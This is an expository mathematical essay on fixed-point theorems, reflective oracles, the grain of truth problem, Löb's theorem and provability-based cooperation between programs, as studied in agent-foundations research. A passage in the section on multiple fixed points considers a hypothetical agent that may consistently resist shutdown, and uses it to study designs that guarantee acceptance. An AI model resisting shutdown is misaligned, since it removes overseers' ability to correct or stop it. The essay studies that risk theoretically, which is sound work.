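Game theorists let players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and in Matching Pennies the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. But the standard theory starts from a list of the players and treats them as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat other agents as an ordinary part of their environment, so they needed to prove that such agents could make consistent predictions about one another.

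### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

By L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function f from a set K to itself has at least one fixed point, a point x where f(x) = x, if K is a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

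When K is the interval from 0 to 1, the proof is short. Since f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1. Because f is continuous, f(x) − x must equal 0 for some x in the interval, and that x is a fixed point. With several agents, x is a list of forecasts, and f(x) is the list of actual probabilities once every agent has seen the forecasts.

Each hypothesis matters, as these functions without fixed points show:

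| Hypothesis dropped | Set K | f(x) | Why there is no fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| K is convex | Only 0 and 1 | 1 − x | The two points change places |
| K is closed | Numbers above 0, up to 1 | x/2 | Only 0 would work, and K doesn't contain it |
| K is bounded | All numbers from 0 upwards | x + 1 | Every number increases |
| f is continuous | 0 to 1 | 1 if x ≤ ½, otherwise 0 | f jumps past the value it would need |
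| f stays inside K | 0 to 1 | x + 2 | Every point leaves the set |

The function on the two points 0 and 1 represents the contrary agent when predictions must be yes or no. Allowing probabilities adds all the points between 0 and 1, which makes the set convex. The discontinuous function represents the agent that reacts too sharply to changes in the prediction.

If one of these hypotheses fails, the theorem doesn't settle whether a fixed point exists, and the function may still have one. For example, f(x) = x² has a fixed point at 1 on the interval (0, 1], which isn't closed.

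Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to correspondences, which assign to each point x a set F(x) of points instead of a single point. These suit agents that choose the best option, because an agent facing a tie may take either option or randomise. A fixed point of a correspondence is an x that belongs to F(x). For the same kind of set K, Kakutani's theorem guarantees one if:

- F(x) is never empty.
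- F(x) is always convex.
- F has a closed graph. This means that if the points x₁, x₂, … approach x, the points y₁, y₂, … approach y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x).

Now let the sharply reacting agent respond in any way to a forecast of exactly ½. F(x) contains only 1 when x is below ½, only 0 when x is above ½, and every number from 0 to 1 when x is ½. All the hypotheses hold, and ½ is a fixed point.

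Small changes to this example remove the fixed point. If the agent must choose 0 or 1 at ½ without randomising, F(½) is {0, 1}, which isn't convex and doesn't contain ½. If it must choose 1 there, the graph of F isn't closed, because forecasts slightly above ½ all lead to 0 but F(½) doesn't contain 0. If F(x) is {1} up to ¼, {0} from ¾ upwards, and empty in between, F satisfies the other hypotheses but has no fixed point.

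### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle. A query (M, p) asks whether program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p, where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. M may consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
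- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. It makes each random choice independently, so we can describe the whole oracle by listing its probability of answering 1 to each query.

The contrary agent becomes a program M that queries the oracle about (M, ½) and returns the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than ½, the oracle would always answer 1, so 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were less than ½, the oracle would always answer 0, so 1 − q would be 1, also a contradiction. The only consistent value of q is therefore ½.

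The oracle's probability of answering 1 depends on the threshold. If the contrary program queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − q = 0.3, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

Other programs can still use the oracle to learn how the contrary program behaves. In the version with threshold ½, the oracle always answers 1 to (M, 0.4) and 0 to (M, 0.6), which places the probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A program can narrow this range with more queries and estimate the probability as closely as it likes.

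### Why a reflective oracle exists

The definition is circular because the oracle's correct answers depend on how programs behave, and the programs' behaviour depends on the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists, using Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces.

A candidate consists of two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. One list gives query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The other gives eval(M), a guess at the probability that program M returns 1. A partly run program counts as a separate program with its own entry. Most candidates are badly wrong. For example, one might give an eval of 0.2 to a program that always returns 1.

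**The correction.** The correspondence takes a candidate and returns every candidate that corrects it by these rules. The new query(M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) is greater than p, 0 if it is less than p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new eval(M) depends on what M does in its next step:

- If M stops and returns 0 or 1, the new value is that number. If M stops with any other output, the new value can be any number from 0 to 1.
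- If M moves to a state N without using chance, the new value is eval(N).
- If M tosses a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, the new value is r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′).
- If M consults the oracle and moves to N₀ after the answer 0 and to N₁ after the answer 1, the new value is (1 − q) · eval(N₀) + q · eval(N₁), where q is the old entry for that query.

The set of candidates is convex, because the average of two candidates is another candidate. The set must also be compact, which being closed and bounded doesn't guarantee in infinitely many dimensions. Compactness here means that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence in which each entry converges, and it holds because every entry lies between 0 and 1.

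The correction rules either fix an entry at one number or let it take any value from 0 to 1, so the set of corrected candidates is always nonempty and convex.

The last condition to check is that the graph is closed. The rules for eval use only addition and multiplication, so they still hold in the limit. For query, suppose the values of eval(M) in a sequence of candidates approach a limit greater than p. From some point on, these values are greater than p, so the corrected answers are all 1, and so is their limit. The same reasoning works if the limit is less than p. If the limit is exactly p, the rule permits any answer, and without that freedom the graph would not be closed.

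At a fixed point, the correction can leave both lists unchanged. Let an oracle answer 1 to each query with the probability in the fixed point's query list. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M) is at least the probability that M has returned 1 by a given step, and at most the probability that it hasn't returned 0 by then. If M is certain to return 0 or 1 eventually, these bounds converge to the probability that M returns 1, so eval(M) equals that probability. The rules for query are then exactly the conditions for a reflective oracle.

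If M might run forever, the bounds can differ, and the oracle then treats M as if it returned 1 with some probability between them. For a program that never stops, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

We can run the contrary program through the proof. After the answer 0 it returns 1, and after the answer 1 it returns 0. If the entries for those two states are already correct, the new eval(M) is 1 minus the old query(M, ½). Here is what happens if we start with a poor guess and keep applying the correction:

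| Round | query(M, ½) | eval(M) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

Round 6 repeats round 2, so the values cycle forever. But there is a fixed point at which both numbers are ½. Since eval(M) equals the threshold there, query(M, ½) can stay at ½, which keeps eval(M) at 1 − ½ = ½. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that this point exists, but repeated correction doesn't lead to it.

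### How agents use the oracle

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use a reflective oracle to choose the better one. Let u(a) be the expected utility of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability ½(1 + u(1) − u(0)), and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The oracle answers 0 or 1, and the agent takes that action. If u(0) = 0.8 and u(1) = 0.6, E returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0.

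The program E can simulate a world containing other agents of the same kind. No agent loops forever, because each consults the oracle once instead of running the others' reasoning.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. Every Nash equilibrium of a game also corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers make each player choose heads half the time.

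Conversely, any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can compute an oracle for a finite set of n queries, provided that the programs ask only about queries in that set and each consults the oracle at most B times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the set into a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria supply suitable answers. For the contrary program, this game has three players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. A second player, the copy, supplies the answer that the program receives, and the third player's payoffs force the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player.

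### The grain of truth problem

These agents already know how the others make decisions. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, players have to learn this from experience. Their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means they assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over strategies in that class.

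*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any belief over the class. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until a fixed step or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, which is also a strategy in the class.

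The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. If we add it to the class and players consider it possible, their best responses no longer belong to the class.

Larger classes have similar problems. The class of all computable strategies is too small, because the best response to a mixture of them usually needs more computing power than any of them has. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and no probability distribution can give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class.

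John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, including Matching Pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once. As Wyeth and colleagues state them, they are:

- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry.** Simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming the actions, produce another strategy in the class.
- **Purity.** For every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one whose moves all have more than some fixed positive probability under the randomising strategy.
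- **Consistency.** Each player has a response in the class that is best or nearly best.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result by giving up purity. Their class contains every strategy that a program can compute with a given reflective oracle. One of these strategies goes through a list of all programs and, at step t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program t. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, and at that step the contrary strategy gives probability 0 to the deterministic strategy's move. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but it may lie outside the class.

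Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result. Suppose we add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in Matching Pennies. The two actions then almost never have equal value, so rational players don't randomise. If each player could predict the other's move, each would exploit it, so the players either fail to predict each other or don't act rationally.

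Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also decides how to treat programs that never stop, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. The argument depends on this exact tie, so it doesn't cover players who don't share an oracle.

### The corrected proof

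Their solution for a known, repeated game has four main steps:

1. List all programs that can consult the oracle. Some may run for ever, but the oracle assigns probabilities to their missing outputs, so each program yields a complete strategy.
2. Construct a strategy ζ that serves as a belief about an unknown opponent. For every strategy π in the class there is a positive number c such that ζ gives each possible sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. A player who believes ζ therefore never rules out what the opponent really does.
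3. Show that ζ itself belongs to the class. The program for ζ has to refer to its own completed probabilities, which it estimates by querying the oracle about itself.
4. Show that the class contains a best response to ζ. A program can estimate the value of each action, but an estimate can't settle an exact tie. The oracle compares the actions and may randomise if they are equally good.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, for any small ε, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't start out knowing each other's strategies or payoffs, and they don't have to randomise deliberately to learn.

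Leike and colleagues announced a general solution in a 2016 paper. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, write that the paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem". Leike and colleagues suggested that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't construct the required class or give a proof. They also said that all players must know the others are Bayesian, which isn't necessary.

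The correction doesn't affect the 2016 paper's main theorem, which concerns players who don't know what game they are playing. A Bayesian player may never learn to play well in such a game, because it may wrongly believe that trying something new is too dangerous. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. These players learn to give nearly best responses. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about players who always choose what looks best, and for those players the gap remained until 2024.

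### Agents that also predict their own actions

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a version of the ideal agent AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the results about it assumed that its policy belonged to the class of policies it considered possible for itself, but nobody had constructed a class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct one.

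In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. They propose a new kind of oracle that answers questions about a single predictor, ρ. ρ is a weighted average of all suitable programs, each of which generates a possible history of the agent and its surroundings and may consult the oracle.

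Let ρ(b | h) be the probability that the next bit is b after a history h. For every b, h and fraction p, the oracle must satisfy:

- If ρ(b | h) > p, it always answers 1.
- If ρ(b | h) < p, it always answers 0.

It may randomise if the two are equal. When an oracle meets this condition, Meulemans and colleagues call ρ a reflective universal inductor. They warn that such a self-consistent fixed point "is not guaranteed" to exist, because the oracle must describe an average of programs whose behaviour depends on the oracle. They then prove that a fixed point exists for every prior in a broad class, again using Fan's version of Kakutani's theorem.

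The proof requires each program to fix the maximum number of queries it will make for each bit of output before it consults the oracle about that bit. Without this limit, a program could repeat a query until the answer is 1 and then print a bit. If the oracle answers 1 with probability τ, the program eventually prints a bit with probability 1 for every τ above 0, but with probability 0 when τ is 0. This jump could violate the closed-graph condition. With at most N queries, the probability is 1 − (1 − τ)ᴺ, which changes smoothly with τ.

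Reflective oracles don't need this restriction because they can assign any missing probability to the outputs 0 or 1. Meulemans and colleagues consider that a drawback, since programs that never stop can then influence predictions in arbitrary ways. In their own construction, such programs contribute nothing. But their agents must all use the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors and plan over an infinite future.

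The existence proof also doesn't show that an agent with accurate beliefs about itself will choose well. Meulemans and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent repeatedly plays "up" or "down". Playing up earns a small reward as long as the agent has never played down. Playing down earns nothing at first, but after enough consecutive downs it earns 1 per step.

Suppose the small reward is 0.5, the reward of 1 starts with the third consecutive down, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Always playing up is worth 5, and always playing down is worth 8.1. An agent that plans two steps ahead and expects to play up from then on will play up, because two downs would earn nothing before it switched back to up. Its prediction about itself therefore comes true.

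Catt and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out this behaviour by assuming that the agent's actual choices reveal enough about the value of the actions it doesn't take. Wyeth and colleagues noted that nobody had shown this assumption to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues use the up-and-down example to construct priors for which it fails. In another theorem, they avoid the assumption by having agents plan further and further ahead as time passes.

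### Many fixed points and no rule for choosing one

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee at least one fixed point, but there may be many. Suppose an agent accepts shutdown exactly when it predicts that it will. We can write it as a program M that sends the oracle the query (M, ½) and returns the answer, where 1 means accepting shutdown. If the oracle always answers 1, M always accepts, and if it always answers 0, M always resists, so the answer is correct in both cases. An oracle that answers 1 half the time is also consistent.

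A proof that this agent can predict itself accurately therefore doesn't show that it accepts shutdown. A designer would have to prove that it accepts at every fixed point, or find a way to select a fixed point where it does. The contrary program is easier to reason about, because every reflective oracle makes it return 1 with probability ½.

The same ambiguity affects groups. Two drivers approaching each other are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and each arrangement corresponds to a reflective oracle. If the drivers consult different oracles, one for keeping left and one for keeping right, they crash, even though each oracle is consistent by itself. The equilibrium theorems assume that all players share one oracle, which coordinates their choices. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify in the real world. They think it is more reasonable for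 an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

An agent's abilities also depend on which reflective oracle it has. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any strategy, some reflective oracle lets a program carry it out, because the oracle can fill in the missing outputs of a program that never stops. They leave open how special reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether a given prior has only one reflective universal inductor.

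The original existence proof gives no method for finding an oracle, and Leike and colleagues note that it uses the axiom of choice. They found a limit-computable oracle, which an algorithm approaches by trying approximate answers to more and more queries and backtracking when it finds an inconsistency. The original proof guarantees that this search never runs out of consistent possibilities.

No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to arbitrary accuracy. If one could, a program could estimate, to within ⅓, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a query about the program's own output, and then output the opposite of the likelier answer. This program uses no randomness, so the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, and the prediction would be wrong.

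*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles as an excellent approach to agents that are part of their own world. Its main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory applies to agents that improve themselves. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite its code to reason faster, as a real agent might.

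## Self-reference in agents that reason by proof

A reflective oracle has correct answers about other programs by definition, whereas an agent that reasons by proof may act only on answers it derives from axioms. When such an agent reasons about itself or about other agents that act on proofs, its proofs have to refer to what can be proved. Some natural specifications are then unsatisfiable, even though a valid proof from true axioms can't lead to a false conclusion.

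### The diagonal lemma

Logicians assign a code number to every formula of arithmetic, so that a statement about numbers can also be a statement about formulas. Write ⌜A⌝ for the code of A. According to the diagonal lemma, for any property F that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ for which Peano arithmetic (PA) proves

ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

So ψ is true exactly when its own code has the property F.

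The construction of ψ uses formulas with one blank. A program can fill a formula's blank with that formula's own code, so arithmetic can describe this operation. Let β(x) be the formula "if you fill the blank of the formula with code x with its own code, the result has property F". Filling the blank in β with β's own code gives ψ. This sentence attributes F to the result of that same operation, which is ψ itself.

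### Löb's theorem

Let □A be the arithmetical sentence that PA proves A. Three facts about provability are enough for what follows:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
3. PA proves that □A implies □□A.

The list doesn't include □A → A, the claim that A is true if PA proves it. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves □A → A only if it also proves A.

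For the proof, use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "□ψ → A". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), from line 1 by facts 1 and 2.
3. □ψ → □A, from line 2, because □ψ implies □□ψ by fact 3.
4. □ψ → A, from line 3 and the assumption that □A → A.
5. ψ, because line 4 is the sentence to which ψ is equivalent.
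6. □ψ, from line 5 by fact 1.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

Suppose A is the sentence 0 = 1. Since PA disproves 0 = 1, the claim □A → A is equivalent to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also holds for stronger theories whose axioms a program can list.

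### An agent that trusts its successor's proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose a parent agent may take an action only if it proves, in some theory T that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), that the action is safe. One of its possible actions is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

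The parent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor worth building will think of things that the parent hasn't. It has to argue in general terms. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe, and therefore b will be safe. The last step needs the following principle for every action b:

□Safe(b) → Safe(b),

where □ now refers to proofs in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T also proves that b is safe. A parent that could justify its trust in this way would therefore have a proof that every action is safe, including actions that T proves to be unsafe, and T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, this argument isn't available to the parent, even when the successor is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

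A designer could permit the agent to build copies of itself without a proof, but that permission wouldn't cover successors with better methods of reasoning, which are the ones a self-improving agent would most want to build.

Another approach is to let each successor use a weaker theory than its parent. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Suppose any harm would eventually show up in a finite calculation. If PA proved a false claim of safety, that calculation would give a PA proof of the opposite, so PA would be inconsistent. The added axiom in PA+1 rules this out, so an agent that uses PA+1 can trust PA's proofs of safety. By the same reasoning, a parent that uses PA+3 can build a successor that uses PA+2, but the third successor uses plain PA and can't use this method to trust another agent's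 proofs.

A technique called parametric polymorphism lets every generation of agents use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If the successor has proved a statement about κ, the parent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1, provided that κ is greater than 0. An agent may act only if it proves that nothing will go wrong for κ generations. Its successor will have proved the same thing, counting from the successor's own action, so the parent may conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 generations after its own. The parent then checks its own generation, which brings the total to the required κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

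Mathematical models show that the new axioms are consistent if the rest of the theory is true. When κ is 0, the axioms require nothing, so they are true. If all the axioms are true when κ is 5, then so is everything that follows from them, and this makes the new axioms true when κ is 6. The same step works for every number. The theory avoids the problem raised by Löb's theorem because it never proves that κ is greater than 0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered such technical solutions only a partial answer to the puzzle of how a rational agent can trust itself. Researchers later implemented a related form of self-trust in the proof assistant HOL.

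### Trust without proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if the agent doesn't prefer to modify that later self. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

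In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Then any policy that involves self-modification is exactly as good as the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already made every choice has no later decisions to trust.

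Another version chooses each action separately, which can lead it to settle on a worse outcome. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability q, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green, so it presses red whenever q is above ⅔. Such an agent would benefit from modifying itself to press green.

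The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* therefore needs five assumptions to show that the second version never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption limits each self-modification to changing the agent's response to a single observation. Another requires the agent not to underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it doesn't yet know what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

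The results are described as sketches, with no example of an agent that meets all five assumptions. An agent to which every outcome is equally good would meet several of them trivially, so a useful example would need an agent that prefers some outcomes to others. That agent would also need probabilities about its own probabilities, because the assumptions refer to the agent's expectations about its own expectations.

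### A program that cooperates if it can prove cooperation

Suppose two programs that can read each other's source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself gets 2 against a copy, but adding a comment to one of them makes both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates with an opponent exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

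When FairBot plays against itself, each copy seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists how a version of this game would end. All of them either expected both copies to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

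Let A be the sentence that the first copy cooperates with the second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. From the programs' definitions, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each part, so PA also proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both copies cooperate. The argument doesn't require the copies to be identical, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages.

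Two FairBots are an equilibrium in the choice of programs. A program playing against FairBot gets 1 if it defects and at most 2 if it cooperates, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives this equilibrium for work on programs that choose their actions by reading each other's policies.

### Why such definitions have exactly one solution

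FairBot's move is defined in terms of what PA can prove about that same move, and the modal fixed-point theorem guarantees that such definitions make sense. Suppose a definition has the form p ↔ φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ), where φ consists of □, the usual logical connectives and the listed sentences, and every p in φ is inside the scope of a □. Then there is a formula ψ, built from q₁, …, qₙ alone, for which provability logic proves

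ψ ↔ φ(ψ, q₁, …, qₙ).

A companion theorem adds that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The requirement that p be inside a □ matters, as these examples show:

| Definition | Solution |
|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | p is true, by Löb's theorem |
| p ↔ not □p | p is equivalent to "PA is consistent" |
| p ↔ not p | None |
| p ↔ p | Every sentence |

The previous section considered an agent that accepts shutdown exactly when it predicts that it will accept. That agent could consistently accept, resist or toss a coin. Requiring a proof instead of a prediction leaves only one solution: an agent that accepts exactly when it proves that it will accept must accept, and one that resists exactly when it proves that it will resist must resist. The designer's choice of which action requires a proof therefore determines what the agent does, although both rules sound like ways of making the agent act as it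 expects to.

You can calculate a program's move mechanically, in stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, □A counts as true if A was true at every earlier stage, so □A is true for every A at stage 0, which has no earlier stages. The program's real move is the one on which the stages settle. A proof in PA that the program makes this move exists exactly when the move appears at every stage, and a proof in PA+1 exists exactly when it appears at every stage from stage 1 on.

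| Program and opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

DefectBot always defects. PA proves this, so unless PA is inconsistent, it can't also prove that DefectBot cooperates. "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". Since PA is consistent, FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, but PA can't, because it would then have proved its own consistency.

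This difference matters for the design of PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues introduced it because FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, which always cooperates and which FairBot could safely exploit. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. If it used PA for both tests, it would never find a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and it would defect against both FairBot and itself.

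PrudentBot also has to look for a proof about how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind can't rely only on proofs about how the opponent treats the agent itself. FairBot and CooperateBot would both provably cooperate with it, so it couldn't tell them apart.

No program can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while other programs can get 3. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker definition of optimality that was neither trivial nor vacuous, but left the question open.

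### Proofs of limited length

No one could run FairBot, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, looks only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it doesn't find one. Two copies defect when k is too small for any useful proof.

Critch proves that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate when k is large, using a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system proves this. For FairBotₖ playing against itself, p(k) is "both cooperate" and f(k) is k.

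The theorem makes several demands on the proof system:

- It can represent every computable function.
- It writes a number k in about log k symbols, as ordinary digits do. If it used k strokes, writing the number would take up the whole allowance.
- It lets proofs define abbreviations, so that they don't have to repeat long expressions.
- It can confirm a short proof without needing a vastly longer one. If confirming a proof of n characters takes at most ℰ(n) characters, then f(k) must grow faster than ℰ applied to any multiple of log k.

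Critch expects ℰ(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

For two different programs to cooperate, each must also search longer when its opponent's source code is longer. If f(k) = (log₂ k)², the extra allowance for an opponent of ℓ characters must exceed 6ℓ² characters, which is 6 million for an opponent of 1,000 characters. Any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof within these limits will cooperate with each other if their basic allowances are large enough.

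Critch gives no figure for that threshold, and searching for proofs is slow because even a two-symbol alphabet allows more than 10⁹⁰ texts of 300 characters. In terms of the levels of existence set out earlier, FairBotₖ is computable, but nobody has shown that blind search is practical for a version large enough to cooperate with itself. Barasz and colleagues also point out that the setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

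### Probabilities for one's own probabilities

A reasoner might want a truth predicate for its own language, with True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Alfred Tarski proved that this is impossible. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ equivalent to "not True(⌜λ⌝)". Taking A to be λ then gives True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ not True(⌜λ⌝), which is a contradiction.

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz replaced truth with probability. An excerpt from their paper in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains what they disliked about earlier responses. One is to discuss truth only in a richer language. Another is to treat sentences like λ as neither true nor false, but then many useful sentences about the reasoner itself also lack a truth value.

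Let P(A) be the probability that the reasoner gives to A, and let P⌜A⌝ be the expression for that number in the reasoner's own language. The probabilities must be coherent, which means that tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The natural condition for self-knowledge is that, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < P⌜A⌝ < b) = 1.

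No coherent reasoner meets this condition, because there is a sentence G equivalent to "P⌜G⌝ < 1". If P(G) is below 1, the condition makes the reasoner certain of that, and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that P⌜G⌝ is below 1, and the condition then implies that P(G) is below 1.

The weakened condition keeps only one direction:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P⌜A⌝ < b) = 1.

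The reasoner can now give G probability 1. It is certain that its probability for G is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on, but it wrongly believes that the probability falls short of 1 by some tiny amount.

Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P⌜H⌝ < 0.3". If P(H) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that and so certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. If P(H) were above 0.3, it would be certain that H is false, which would make P(H) equal to 0. So P(H) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner knows this to any number of decimal places, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that the true value is very slightly lower.

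Christiano and his co-authors proved that a coherent reasoner can meet the weakened condition. They spent a week at a workshop showing that one version after another couldn't work before they found this one. The proof maps each coherent probability assignment P to the set of all coherent assignments P′ that give probability 1 to every statement "a < P⌜A⌝ < b" that is true of P. A form of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, and such a P meets the condition.

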